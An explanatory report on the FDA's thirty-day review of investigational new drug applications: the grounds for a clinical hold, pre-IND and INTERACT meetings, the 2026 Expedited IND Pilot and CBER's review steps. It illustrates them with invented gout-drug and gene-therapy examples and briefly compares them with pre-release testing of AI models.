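# Pre-IND meetings and informal FDA negotiation before and during the thirty-day review

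## The investigational drug application, the thirty-day wait and the clinical hold

An investigational new drug application, or IND, is the file that a company, university or doctor sends to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing an unapproved drug in people. The agency then has thirty days to review it. The trial may begin after that unless FDA has imposed a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already under way.

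The sponsor is whoever starts the trial and takes responsibility for it, often a drug company but sometimes a government agency, a hospital or a single physician. FDA issued the rules for sponsors in 1987 as Part 312 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Investigational New Drug Application*, and has amended them many times since. A new drug ordinarily needs marketing approval before anyone may ship it, but once an IND is in effect, it exempts the drug from that requirement so that the sponsor can run trials. Some trials of drugs already on the market also need an IND, for instance when a higher dose or a different group of patients makes the drug significantly riskier.

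Trials of a new drug generally go through three phases. Phase 1 includes the first use in humans, usually in 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers, and is used to study how the body handles the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, usually in no more than several hundred patients with the disease. Phase 3 enrolls from several hundred to several thousand people and gathers the evidence FDA later uses to decide whether to allow sales. The first IND for a new compound is therefore normally a request to start Phase 1, when everything known about the drug's safety comes from the laboratory.

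### What the sponsor files

Four parts of the application do most of the work of showing that a trial is safe to start.

The chemistry, manufacturing and controls (CMC) section describes what the drug consists of, who makes it and how, and which tests confirm its identity, strength and purity. It also has to show that the product stays stable throughout the trial. The amount of detail required grows with the scope of the trial. A very short study needs only short-term stability data, and FDA does not expect final specifications until the end of the development program.

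The toxicology section reports the drug's effects on animals and on cells in the laboratory. The sponsor must present the evidence behind its conclusion that the trial is reasonably safe, and must identify the people who drew that conclusion and their qualifications. For each toxicology study that mainly supports the safety of the proposed trial, FDA wants the full data in tables so its reviewers can examine them. In September 2026, FDA issued a rule that replaces references to "animal" testing with the broader term "nonclinical", which covers methods such as organ-on-a-chip systems. The rule does not change the standard of evidence.

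The protocol is the written plan for who may enroll in the trial, what doses they get and how staff monitor them. A Phase 1 protocol can be little more than an outline giving the estimated number of participants, the safety exclusions and the dosing plan. It needs detail only where safety depends on it, such as in checks of vital signs and blood chemistry. Protocols for Phases 2 and 3 must describe every aspect of the study.

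The investigator's brochure is for the doctors who will give the drug. It summarizes the drug's effects in animals and, if data exist, in humans, and describes the side effects to expect and the precautions to take.

Besides these four parts, the application includes a plan for the coming year, a record of any earlier human use (including any country that withdrew the drug for safety reasons) and a cover sheet. On the cover sheet, the sponsor promises not to begin studies before the IND is in effect, and that an institutional review board, the ethics committee that oversees research on human subjects, will review and approve each study.

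In *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*, Karim Mikhail, acting director of one of the two FDA centers that review INDs, writes that the laboratory safety data are usually ready first, then the manufacturing data, and finally the clinical protocol. The sponsor ordinarily waits until the whole package is complete before submitting any of it. By the time FDA's formal review starts, the animal studies are finished and paid for, and an objection to one of them costs far more to fix than it would have a year earlier.

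### Who reviews it

The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) reviews INDs for most drugs, and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) reviews those for vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies. Within each center, the application goes to a review division, whose director, or someone acting for the director, decides whether to order a hold. The reviewers' disciplines correspond to the parts of the application. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* groups its examples of reasons for a hold under product quality, pharmacology and toxicology, and clinical review.

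In every phase, FDA's first aim is to protect the safety and rights of the participants. In Phases 2 and 3, it also assesses whether the study is scientifically good enough to support a later decision on approval. In Phase 1, it leaves that judgment largely to the sponsor. FDA's commentary on the rules, *New Drug Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3*, concludes that the agency should "defer to sponsors on matters of Phase 1 study design." A safe first-in-human trial can therefore go ahead even if it is unlikely to produce much useful information.

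### The thirty-day default

Under section 312.40, an IND goes into effect thirty days after FDA receives it, unless FDA notifies the sponsor of a clinical hold. If the agency receives a file on March 1 and sends nothing, the IND is in effect on March 31 and doctors may start giving the drug, provided the ethics committee has approved the study. FDA can also end the wait early by sending a "safe to proceed" letter, as lawyers at the firm Arnold & Porter describe in *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026).

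Under the IND rule, a trial can start if an overworked or undecided reviewer does nothing, whereas in a system of approvals the same inaction would stop it. To stop a trial under the IND rule, FDA has to find a ground for doing so, and someone with authority has to issue the order, before the thirty days run out.

Some emergency research enrolls people who cannot give consent, such as unconscious patients. A sponsor planning such a study must file a separate IND and wait for FDA's written authorization, even if thirty days pass without a response.

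The thirty-day wait also applies to the application, not to each trial under it. Once an IND is in effect, the sponsor can add a new protocol and begin that study, with no fixed waiting period, as soon as it has sent the protocol to FDA and the ethics committee has approved it. FDA can still order a hold on the new study. For most drugs, the first thirty days are therefore the only time the rules require a sponsor to wait while FDA reviews its submission.

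### The clinical hold

When FDA puts a proposed trial on hold, nobody may receive the drug. When it puts a running trial on hold, the sponsor may not start any new participants on the drug, and those already taking it should come off it unless FDA specifically allows them to continue for their own safety. A full hold stops the whole trial, while a partial hold stops only some of it, for example by barring new enrollment or higher doses while other dosing goes on, as the company DecenTrialz explains in *What Happens When the FDA Places a Clinical Trial on Hold?*

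FDA cannot order a hold for any reason it likes. Section 312.42(b) gives five grounds for stopping a Phase 1 trial:

- The trial exposes people, or would expose them, to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The doctors whom the IND names as investigators lack the training and experience to run it.
- The investigator's brochure is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
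- The IND does not contain enough of the required information for FDA to assess the risks.
- The trial concerns a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and it shuts out men or women who could have children because the drug might harm fertility or a future child. (There are exceptions, for instance when another trial admits the excluded group.)

All five grounds also apply to Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials, and FDA may stop one of these later trials if its design is clearly inadequate to meet its stated objectives. Further grounds cover special cases, such as when patients get unapproved drugs outside ordinary trials or when a loosely designed study draws patients away from a properly controlled one.

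The first ground, an unreasonable and significant risk to participants, is broad. Poor manufacturing, for example, is not on the list, although it is among the reasons for terminating an IND. FDA's commentary explains that the agency can still order a hold if a manufacturing fault poses such a risk. FDA's examples include a product with an impurity that may be a health hazard and a product that cannot stay chemically stable through the trial. Other examples concern the protocol, such as a plan to dose every participant at once, without waiting to see how the first person fares, when the drug has a high potential for sudden, unpredictable reactions.

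The fourth ground, missing information, puts the burden of proof on the sponsor. FDA can impose a hold without showing that a drug is dangerous if the file lacks the information needed to judge the risk, as when the animal studies do not support the dose or length of treatment that the protocol proposes. *Clinical Hold Decision*, an older page from a CDER handbook, describes the test as whether the center "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that the study can go ahead without unreasonable risk. The trial can start if FDA does not act within the thirty days, but a gap in the data is enough reason for the agency to stop it before then.

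FDA can impose a hold by telephone, but it must send a written explanation as soon as possible and within thirty days at most. The sponsor then answers every deficiency in the hold letter, and FDA has another thirty days to reply. During the initial review, the sponsor may begin the trial if thirty days pass without a hold, but after a hold the trial stays stopped until FDA tells the sponsor that it may proceed, even if the agency misses its deadline. Sponsors therefore have a strong reason to settle a reviewer's concern before it leads to a hold.

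### What a count of orders leaves out

FDA can write to or telephone a sponsor about a weakness in an IND at any time. Under section 312.41, such comments are "solely advisory" unless a hold order comes with them, and the sponsor need not change anything or reply. But the office giving the advice can also order a hold, and the rules require it to try to settle the matter with the sponsor first, unless patients face immediate and serious risk.

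Suppose a company wants to give a new drug for four weeks, but its animal studies lasted only two. On day 20 of the review, a toxicology reviewer calls to say that the data do not cover the second half of the trial. The company cuts the dosing to two weeks, and the trial begins after day 30. FDA has halved the participants' exposure to the drug, but this change would not appear in a count of clinical holds. FDA's influence would also be missing from the count if the company had heard the same advice a year earlier and filed a two-week protocol from the start.

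The hold rate, the share of applications that receive a clinical hold order, therefore mostly reflects disagreements that sponsors and reviewers did not settle in time. If they often settle disagreements before any order, the rate alone is probably a poor measure of the FDA's influence. It could be low because the agency reshapes many trials through conversation, or because it seldom objects. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing what sponsors changed and whether they would have changed it anyway.

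Some evidence suggests that the prospect of a hold influences sponsors who never receive one. Mikhail writes that companies fearing holds "routinely over-submit data." Mikhail was arguing for a reform and had reason to stress the point, and studies that FDA did not need show its influence over sponsors without adding protection. Under the reform, the Expedited IND Pilot, outside research institutions will advise sponsors as they prepare an IND, and FDA will comment on each part as it arrives. The thirty-day clock will start only when the last part is in. An FDA fact sheet lists "minimizing the need for clinical holds" as a goal. If the pilot works, holds will become rarer while FDA gains more say over what sponsors file, so the number of holds could become a poor measure of FDA's influence.

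The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence. Government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate advanced AI models, in some cases before release. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that new models might have to go through a process and be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The executive order that followed in June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), went less far. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to thirty days before other trusted partners get them, and it stated that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing.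 By September, Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The drug precedent may help show how much such a power would add. A testing institute could do much of the same work through voluntary reviews if FDA gets its results mainly because its reviewers spot problems that sponsors are glad to fix, but not if sponsors listen mainly because a hold may follow.

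## Preparing and holding a pre-IND meeting

A pre-IND meeting is a formal consultation between a sponsor and FDA before the sponsor files its IND. The sponsor sends written questions about its animal studies, its manufacturing and its first trial, and FDA reviewers answer them in a live meeting or in writing. The meeting is optional, and FDA's advice is not binding.

The main aims of a pre-IND meeting are to agree on the design of the animal studies that must come before human testing and to discuss the scope and design of Phase 1, according to Roule's *Guidance for Industry*, a set of slides for sponsors from FDA's project management staff.

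The timetable comes from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), under which drug companies pay fees to FDA and the agency commits to deadlines in return. *Formal Meetings Between the FDA and Sponsors or Applicants of PDUFA Products* (FDA, 2026), published in August, gives the current deadlines. They are goals, and FDA sometimes misses them. Its usual standard is to meet each goal 90% of the time, as an official explained at FDA's *Public Workshop on Meeting Management Best Practices* (2024).

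### A calendar for an invented trial

Suppose a small company has a new tablet for gout and wants to test it in 40 healthy volunteers, first in single doses and then in daily doses for 14 days. The company has finished short dose-finding studies in rats and dogs but has not begun the longer and far more expensive toxicology studies that will support the IND. FDA receives its meeting request on Monday, January 11, 2027. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the calendar runs as follows.

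| Latest date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2027 | 0 | FDA receives the request and the proposed questions |
| February 1 | 21 | FDA grants or denies the request and sets the format and date |
| February 10 | 30 | FDA receives the briefing package, at least 30 days before the meeting |
| March 10 | 58 | FDA sends preliminary answers, at least 2 days before the meeting |
| March 12 | 60 | The meeting takes place, or FDA sends a written response instead |
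| April 11 | 90 | FDA issues the official minutes, within 30 days of the meeting |
| May 1 | 110 | The company sends any clarifying questions, within 20 days of getting the minutes |
| May 21 | 130 | FDA answers them, within 20 days |

The meeting request must include the format the company wants, the purpose of the meeting, a proposed agenda and a list of attendees. It should also list the questions, grouped by scientific discipline, because FDA uses them to decide which reviewers it needs and whether a live meeting is worthwhile. FDA recommends no more than ten questions, and a question in three parts counts as three. FDA can deny a request that comes too early in development or lacks substantive information.

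The schedule is tightest in early February. If FDA takes its full 21 days to reply, the company has only nine days left to deliver the briefing package. *Pre-IND Meetings*, written by the National Institutes of Health for the researchers and small companies it supports, therefore advises sponsors to have a nearly complete draft before they request the meeting. If the package arrives late, FDA can postpone or cancel the meeting.

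The package summarizes the evidence behind each question. FDA generally wants numbers at this stage, but not full protocols or study reports. If the sponsor only calls a result significant, reviewers have too little information to spot a problem the sponsor missed. If the development plan departs from FDA guidance or precedent, the sponsor should say so and explain why.

The reviewers then meet among themselves, agree on preliminary answers and send them to the company. For the gout trial, the answers would arrive on Wednesday for a meeting on Friday. The company decides which answers it accepts and tells FDA which it still wants to discuss. If the answers are clear enough, it can ask to cancel the meeting, and the answers then become the official record. FDA cautions that cancelling gives up a live discussion, in which the reviewers can raise things the company did not ask about, such as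 a particular safety concern. The company should not send new data or a revised plan at this point, since the reviewers may be unable to comment on them without a new meeting request.

An FDA staff member chairs the meeting, and nobody may record it. Presentations are usually unnecessary because the reviewers have read the package. Either side can sum up, though FDA generally asks the company to do so, which quickly exposes any misunderstanding.

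FDA's minutes are the official record of the meeting. They list agreements, disagreements and tasks in bullet points. They may also include advice that nobody gave during the meeting, which FDA has to mark as an addition. A company that remembers the meeting differently can object in writing. If FDA agrees that the minutes need changing, it issues an addendum, which also records any remaining objections.

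NIH advises the company to include in its IND a document that lists each question, FDA's answer and what the company did in response. This document shows where FDA's advice changed a plan, but only to the extent that the company reports it.

*Operation TrialBlazer*, from the Department of Health and Human Services (FDA's parent department), puts the average time from meeting request to IND at 380 days, with a range of almost 700 days. If the gout company took the average time, it would file on January 26, 2028, and could give the first dose after February 25 unless FDA ordered a hold. The wait for the meeting takes up at most about 60 of the 380 days. Much of the rest probably goes to the animal studies and manufacturing work that sponsors have to report in the IND.

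### What a sponsor can settle at this stage

*Choice of species.* Companies usually test a tablet like this one in a rodent and a larger animal. The animals have to respond to the drug and break it down roughly as people do. If dogs clear the gout drug from their blood within minutes and people take hours, a study in dogs could miss a harm that would show up in the volunteers. An FDA toxicologist who notices this in February 2027 can suggest minipigs before the company starts its long toxicology study in dogs. If the toxicologist notices it only during the thirty-day review, the company will already have paid for a dog study that was the wrong one to run.

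*Length of the toxicology studies.* Animals generally need to receive a drug for at least as long as the people in the trial will. The gout company plans 28 days of dosing in animals to support 14 days in volunteers. It could ask the FDA whether 14 days of animal dosing would be enough, which would be quicker, or whether 28 days would also support a longer trial it is considering.

*Starting dose.* Suppose the highest daily dose that did no harm in the early studies was 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in rats and 10 in dogs. A common method divides each figure by a standard factor for body size, 6.2 for rats and 1.8 for dogs, to estimate the equivalent dose in people:

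- rats: 50 ÷ 6.2 ≈ 8.1 mg/kg
- dogs: 10 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 5.6 mg/kg

The company divides the lower figure, 5.6 mg/kg, by a safety factor of ten. That gives 0.56 mg/kg, or about 33 milligrams for a 60-kilogram adult. If slightly higher doses had damaged the dogs' hearts with no warning signs, FDA might ask for a safety factor of thirty, and the first volunteer would get about 11 milligrams. The company can't set the final dose until the longer studies are done, but it can already ask whether FDA accepts the method and the safety factor.

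*Staggered dosing.* FDA may put a trial on hold for dosing everyone at once if the drug might cause sudden reactions. The gout company could propose giving the drug to one volunteer and a placebo to another, then watching both for 24 hours before dosing the other six in the group. FDA might accept 24 hours or, if the drug lingers in the body, ask for several days.

*Product testing.* The company can ask how much of a known impurity the tablets may contain, which tests each batch must pass and what evidence of stability it needs. NIH's sample questions include whether FDA agrees that the planned quality controls are sufficient for the first studies in humans.

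Counting pre-IND meetings measures FDA's influence no better than counting clinical holds, because some companies arrive with a sound plan and others would have found the flaws in their plan themselves.

### Asking a question that FDA can answer

How much a company learns depends heavily on how it asks. Here is a poor question for the gout trial:

> What toxicology studies does FDA recommend before we start?

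It leaves the reviewers to design the program. They would probably refer the company to published guidance, and the company would have used up one of its ten questions. A better version is:

> Does FDA agree that 28-day studies in rats and dogs, each with a 14-day recovery period, are sufficient to support 14 days of dosing in healthy adults?

The reviewers can answer yes or no, and if the answer is no, they have a specific plan to correct. The company can also put the relevant evidence directly under the question, such as data showing that dogs and human liver cells break the drug down into the same products. NIH gives the same general advice, which is to ask narrow questions, state the company's own position, avoid combining several questions into one, and raise concerns openly.

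Even a good question can get a guarded answer. NIH tells sponsors to expect some replies like "The plan presented appears to be sufficient", followed by a warning that FDA will decide when it reviews the IND. This caution is reasonable, because in March 2027 the reviewers have seen a summary of short studies, and the longer ones may produce unexpected findings. But the company can follow the advice and still face a hold.

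### INTERACT meetings for novel products

The gout tablet is a fairly ordinary product, but a company developing a new kind of gene therapy, for example, may not know which animal could serve as a model. It needs to find out before it can plan the studies that a pre-IND package would describe. For such cases, FDA offers an earlier consultation called INTERACT (Initial Targeted Engagement for Regulatory Advice on CDER and CBER Products). CBER began these meetings as a pilot, and FDA extended them to CDER in fiscal year 2023.

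An INTERACT meeting is for a novel problem that existing guidance does not cover and that could delay the first human trial. Typical subjects are the choice of animal model, the design of early safety studies, a complicated manufacturing process, or laboratory methods that replace animal tests. The company must have chosen a specific product, or at least a strategy for deriving one, and must not yet have had a pre-IND meeting or filed an IND.

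The company must send the briefing package with its meeting request. FDA replies within 21 days and either holds the meeting or sends a written response within 75 days. Before a live meeting, FDA provides preliminary answers at least five days ahead, and the company then has three days to say whether it still wants to meet. FDA does not write full minutes. If the discussion changed its advice, it annotates the preliminary answers and sends them back within 30 days.

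INTERACT meetings are much harder to get than most other kinds. According to figures FDA presented at its workshop, sponsors requested 212 of them between October 2022 and March 2024. FDA granted 113, denied 86 (41%), and converted 13 into other types of meeting. Over the same period, it denied only 6% of requests for Type D meetings, which deal with one or two narrow issues.

The reasons for the denials make the 41% look less severe. Some sponsors had already started or finished the studies they were asking about, so a pre-IND meeting suited them better. Others sent incomplete packages. In some cases, CBER found the question so straightforward that it answered it in its reply and recorded the request as denied, which gave the sponsor advice sooner than a meeting would have.

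### Whether, how and when to ask

The meeting is optional, and an experienced sponsor may learn little from it if its drug closely resembles others and clear guidance exists. Roule suggests meeting when the compound or its intended use is new, when no guidance exists, when the sponsor is new to the field, or when the toxicology results look worrying. The gout company has at least one of these reasons to meet, since its compound is new.

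A pre-IND meeting can also bind a company, because FDA expects it to keep any commitment recorded in the minutes. NIH therefore tells sponsors to be careful about making promises, and notes that they can simply say they will consider FDA's advice. A company that fears the answer to a question will be expensive to follow has some reason not to ask, but the same problem may then come up during the thirty-day review, when there is less time to deal with it.

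FDA may answer a pre-IND meeting request in writing even if the sponsor asked to meet, and it often does. In fiscal year 2023, FDA converted 57% of the pre-IND requests that had asked for another format to written responses, compared with 32% of such INTERACT requests. Some sponsors ask for a written response from the start, so the share of all pre-IND consultations that ended in writing was presumably above 57%.

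FDA's explanation is that sponsors ask many of the same questions at the pre-IND stage, which is also the stage for which it has published the most advice. Workload must matter too. At the workshop, FDA reported around 4,000 formal meetings of all types a year, or about 17 every working day. It met its goal for replying to requests like these on time in each of the six years to 2023. It struggled most with scheduling the meetings and sending written responses on time, although its scheduling record had improved and was nearing the 90% standard.

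For a simple question, the company may lose little from a written answer, which comes within the same 60 days and serves as the official minutes. A meeting is more useful when the answer is unexpected. In a meeting, the gout company could hear that FDA objects to dogs, ask why, and find out whether minipigs would be acceptable. After a written response, it has 20 days to send clarifying questions, and FDA may treat a proposal to use minipigs as a new issue that needs a new request. A Type D meeting can deal with a specific follow-up about an animal study, but FDA has up to 50 days to hold it. A company that thinks it needs a conversation can write back and explain why, and FDA will reconsider the format.

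Timing is the hardest of these choices because FDA generally grants only one pre-IND meeting for each potential application. A company that asks too early has little data and is likely to get a general answer or a refusal. If it waits too long, it will already have paid for the studies that FDA might want to change. For the gout trial, the best time is probably the one in the calendar, after the short dose-finding studies and before the long ones.

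It is unclear how many sponsors manage this. Nguyen writes in *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?* that the meeting typically takes place when the IND package is nearly complete. The average of 380 days between request and filing does not fit that very well, because a company with a nearly complete package would not normally need another year. Perhaps some sponsors come late and others early, as the wide range suggests. Companies may also come with what they think is a nearly complete package and then spend months on extra work that FDA asked for. If so, the meetings have a large influence, but sponsors could have had FDA's advice sooner and at lower cost.

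### Whether early advice helps

The most direct evidence for the value of pre-IND meetings comes from FDA data reported in Pink Sheet's *Pre-IND, End-Of-Phase II Meetings Can Decrease Development Time, FDA Says*. The data indicated that sponsors of new drugs and biologics who held these meetings had shorter clinical development times, and that early meetings made the most difference for rare diseases. The comparison covers only companies that applied for marketing approval, so it cannot show whether a meeting makes a program more likely to reach that stage.

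European studies look at success instead, but at the later stage of marketing approval. The European Medicines Agency gives companies scientific advice on their development plans, and much of it concerns the large trials that support approval. *Factors Associated with Success of Market Authorisation Applications for Pharmaceutical Drugs Submitted to the European Medicines Agency* (Regnstrom et al., 2010) examined 188 applications that the agency decided between 2004 and 2007. Companies that had followed the agency's advice were more likely to win approval, but asking for advice was not by itself associated with approval. Larger companies also did better than smaller ones.

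Hofer and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Scientific Advice from the European Medicines Agency*, found a similar pattern for 2008 to 2012. More than eight in ten applications succeeded when the agency had accepted the trial plan or the company had changed it as advised, compared with about four in ten when the company kept a plan the agency had criticized.

This evidence is somewhat circular, because the agency that advised a company to use a certain comparison drug later judged the application, and it would be expected to prefer trials that followed its advice. The two studies show that advice predicts the agency's later decision, which is valuable to a company, but not that the advice made the drugs safer or the trials better.

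American data on rejected advice support the same conclusion. FDA can refuse to review a marketing application that is plainly incomplete, and it explains why in a refuse-to-file letter. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters for New Drug Applications and Efficacy Supplements and Their Public Disclosure by Applicants* (Chahal et al., 2021) reports that 26.2% of the letters noted that the applicant had ignored advice given before submission. Marketing applications come years after the first IND, so the figure cannot be applied to clinical holds. It also leaves out applicants who ignored FDA's advice and got no such letter. Still, it shows that applicants ignore advice often enough to matter, even when the agency that gave it can refuse to review their application.

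A deeper problem with all these comparisons is that sponsors choose whether to seek advice. Suppose two companies have equally promising drugs. One has an experienced regulatory team, plenty of money and well-organized data. It requests a meeting as a matter of routine, prepares the package properly, and later files a complete IND. The other is short of staff, skips the meeting and files an IND full of gaps. The first would very likely have done better even if FDA had never answered its questions, so a study comparing the two would wrongly attribute the effects of staffing and money to the meeting. Comparing sponsors by whether they followed FDA's advice has the same problem, since a company with little money may not be able to afford to repeat an animal study.

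The bias can also run in the opposite direction. If sponsors follow Roule's suggestions, those that ask for meetings will include many with unfamiliar compounds and worrying toxicology results. Their programs are more likely to have problems whatever FDA tells them, so a simple comparison would make the advice look useless or even harmful. Without knowing which effect is larger, one cannot say whether the published comparisons overstate or understate the benefit.

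A better test would compare similar sponsors who got different amounts of advice for reasons unrelated to their drugs. FDA could randomly assign borderline requests to live meetings or written responses, then count the holds and protocol changes in each group. None of the studies above did anything like this, and none measured clinical holds or harm to trial participants. The safety case for pre-IND advice therefore rests mostly on the argument that a toxicologist who sees a plan before the study starts can easily correct it. That is a good argument, but it does not establish how often such corrections happen.

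### The Expedited IND Pilot

FDA now thinks a single meeting is often too little. Mikhail writes that one non-binding interaction has to resolve the laboratory, manufacturing and clinical questions, and that this is rarely enough for complex products. The Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports FDA's work, recommended better practice in pre-IND meetings in a June report on early-stage trials.

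The agency's main response is the Expedited IND Pilot, which FDA (2026) launched on September 15. The outside advisers, which FDA calls "qualified research institutions", can be academic medical centers, hospital networks or contract research organizations (firms that run trials for drug companies). Under FDA's June proposal, *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), these institutions would screen themselves for conflicts of interest, meet the sponsor regularly, give written recommendations on each part of the IND and share those records with FDA. They would also help ethics review and trial-site preparation go ahead during FDA's review. FDA would still decide whether to order a hold.

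FDA calls the process a rolling submission, which is slightly misleading. *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* (Wicks, 2026) reports from an August webinar that the agency meant a series of discussions before filing, not submitting finished sections of the IND one at a time. This way, the gout company would not have to put everything into one meeting on March 12. It could show FDA its animal study plan in January, adjust it, run the studies, and come back with manufacturing questions in the summer and a draft protocol in the autumn.

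At the same webinar, FDA said it intends to "stay true" to the advice it gives along the way. That could matter more than the extra meetings, because a company has much better reason to spend money following advice it can count on. Wicks notes that what the promise means in practice remains to be seen. Presumably FDA would still change its advice if an animal study showed an unexpected harm.

FDA received more than 200 comments on the proposal, and *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA's expedited IND pilot* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes three industry groups' objections. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization feared an extra layer of review, particularly if FDA has to read both the institution's recommendations and the underlying material. This is a fair reading of the proposal, which had FDA reading both. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America asked what an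 outside institution would add for a company that had already received sufficient feedback at a pre-IND meeting. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine wanted the institutions' duties defined more clearly and worried that large companies would benefit most because they have more money and existing contacts.

Others were more concerned about independence. The National Center for Health Research's *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026) opposes the pilot as proposed, while MRCT Center's *Public Comments submitted to FDA* (2026) supports the goal but warns of added complexity, cost and potential conflicts of interest. FDA expects sponsors to pay the institutions directly after the pilot. An adviser that depends on a company for its fees may hesitate to tell that company to repeat a six-month study. But companies already pay consultants to prepare their INDs, and under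 the pilot FDA would at least see what the advisers recommended. Contract research organizations have a stake because they could be selected as advisers. Their trade association, ACRO (2026), backed the effort and asked for a stakeholder workshop before the launch.

The pilot has no results yet. Applications closed on October 30, 2026, and Nguyen reports that FDA aims to select participants by December 18. The first INDs should follow in 2027, according to BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026). FDA plans to check whether the pilot leads to better submissions, earlier discovery of problems, fewer Phase 1 holds and information requests, and a shorter time to the first trial, but in late October it had not yet worked out exactly how to measure these outcomes.

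The results will be hard to interpret if FDA simply compares the pilot's INDs with ordinary ones. FDA plans to pick participants for diversity of product, company size and adviser rather than at random, and companies that volunteer with an expert partner already in place are likely to be better prepared than most. If there are more suitable applicants than places, FDA could choose some of the participants at random, which would take little extra effort and provide a proper comparison group.

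## What FDA reviewers do during the thirty days

Once an IND arrives, reviewers have thirty days to find anything that could justify a clinical hold, raise it with the sponsor and consider the reply. Reviewers at CBER follow FDA's *SOPP 8201* (2023), an internal procedure for clinical holds. Its current version took effect on January 14, 2026. A companion procedure, FDA's *SOPP 8217* (2026), covers IND handling in general.

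Suppose a small company wants to give nine adults its gene therapy for an inherited muscle disease. It buys the vector, the harmless virus that carries the gene into the patient's cells, from a supplier. CBER receives the company's IND on Friday, March 5, 2027.

### From receipt to the internal meeting

CBER counts the day it receives an IND as Day 1, so if it receives one on Friday, March 5, Day 30 is Saturday, April 3. When Day 30 falls on a weekend or holiday, CBER must contact the sponsor on the working day before, in this case Friday, April 2.

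A supervisor first assigns a regulatory project manager, who runs the review and is the company's main contact. The project manager checks the forms, makes sure the company gets a letter confirming the date of receipt, and links the IND to related files, such as the record of a pre-IND meeting. Supervisors then name the reviewers. A gene therapy would normally need a clinician, a toxicologist and a manufacturing specialist. CBER can add others, and since January 2026 it has been able to add a reviewer for artificial intelligence.

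Each reviewer reads one part of the application and looks for grounds for a hold. A reviewer who finds a possible ground tells the project manager, who calls an internal meeting, which may take place by email. The reviewers who raised the problems should take part, along with their branch chiefs, who supervise the work in each discipline. The rest of the team need not. The group decides whether it would recommend a hold as things stand, and whether the company could do anything in time to prevent one.

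The branch chief for the relevant discipline must agree that an issue is a potential reason for a hold before anyone raises it with the company. This takes time from a short review, but it should stop a single cautious reviewer from using the threat of a hold to get data that the center doesn't need.

### The duty to discuss

Section 312.42(c) of the Code of Federal Regulations requires FDA to try to settle a matter with the sponsor before ordering a hold. This duty begins as soon as FDA concludes that a deficiency may be grounds for a hold, so reviewers should not wait until they are sure it is.

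FDA only has to try to resolve disagreements with the sponsor. The rule sets no minimum time for the sponsor to answer, and discussion does not pause the thirty days. If they still disagree when that period ends, FDA has to order a hold or let the trial go ahead, unless the sponsor withdraws or changes its plans.

The exception for immediate and serious risk probably matters much more for trials already under way than for new INDs, because nobody has yet received the drug under a new application. CBER's step-by-step instructions fit this reading, since they repeat the exception for ongoing trials but not for new applications. A typical case might be a death in one dose group the day before the next group is due to receive a higher dose.

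CBER's procedure also covers a sponsor that has stopped its own trial for safety reasons and is still investigating. The center may then order a hold without first trying to resolve any issues, because neither side yet knows what went wrong. CBER added this case in version 8 of the procedure, in September 2023, according to *CBER revises internal procedures for processing clinical holds, NDAs and BLAs* (Eglovitch, 2023).

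In guidance from October 2000, FDA wrote that, in its experience, discussion can resolve most potential holds, particularly those over inadequate patient monitoring. This is the agency's own account and is 26 years old, but the monitoring example is plausible because a company can add a blood test to its protocol in an afternoon.

CBER used to instruct staff to discuss issues that "may be resolvable", which is narrower than the regulation. A reviewer could read that wording as permission to say nothing about a defect that looked impossible to fix, even though the company might know of a fix that the reviewer did not, such as a finished animal study it had not yet submitted. In January 2026, CBER removed the word "resolvable" from the steps in SOPP 8217, which now direct staff to discuss any issue that may be grounds for a hold.

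### Information requests and Day 21

The discussion usually starts with an information request. The project manager emails the company a list of questions, or sets up a call if the problem is complicated. The request includes a date by which CBER wants the answer, and the company should say how long it expects to take to respond.

CBER aims to send these requests by Day 21, "as resources allow". The center first issued its hold procedure in 1996, and the revision history shows that CBER added the Day 21 target in version 9, on December 15, 2023. The center added it to the companion procedure the same day. Because the target is only an aim, sponsors cannot enforce it, and reviewers can still send questions later.

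Even a request that meets the target leaves little time. The project manager must send the team's recommendation to the division director at least two business days before the deadline. Depending on where the weekends fall, that leaves about five to seven days for the company to reply and the reviewers to read the reply. For the gene therapy, Day 21 is Thursday, March 25, and the recommendation is due on Wednesday, March 31. If the company takes until Monday to reply, the reviewers have two days to read a new protocol and decide whether it is safe.

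Within the thirty days, a company can extend the wait between dosing one patient and the next, tighten a rule for stopping the trial or find a missing test certificate, but it can't repeat a three-month animal study. Whether the company and the FDA can resolve a problem during the review therefore depends at least as much on how long it takes to fix as on how dangerous it is. Changing one line of the protocol may remove a grave risk, while a less serious gap in the laboratory data may lead to a hold because it takes longer to fill.

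Informal talks during the thirty days probably resolve mainly problems with protocols and paperwork. To fix problems with animal studies or manufacturing without a hold, a company has to learn of them earlier. This may explain the design of FDA's Expedited IND Pilot, which Wicks concludes is more about rethinking what happens before the thirty-day review than about speeding up the review itself.

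### The recommendation and the decision

After reading the company's answers, the reviewers settle on a final recommendation. The project manager sends it, with the reasons, to the director of the division responsible for the clinical study. The director can order a full or partial hold or let the trial proceed, and usually emails the decision to the project manager.

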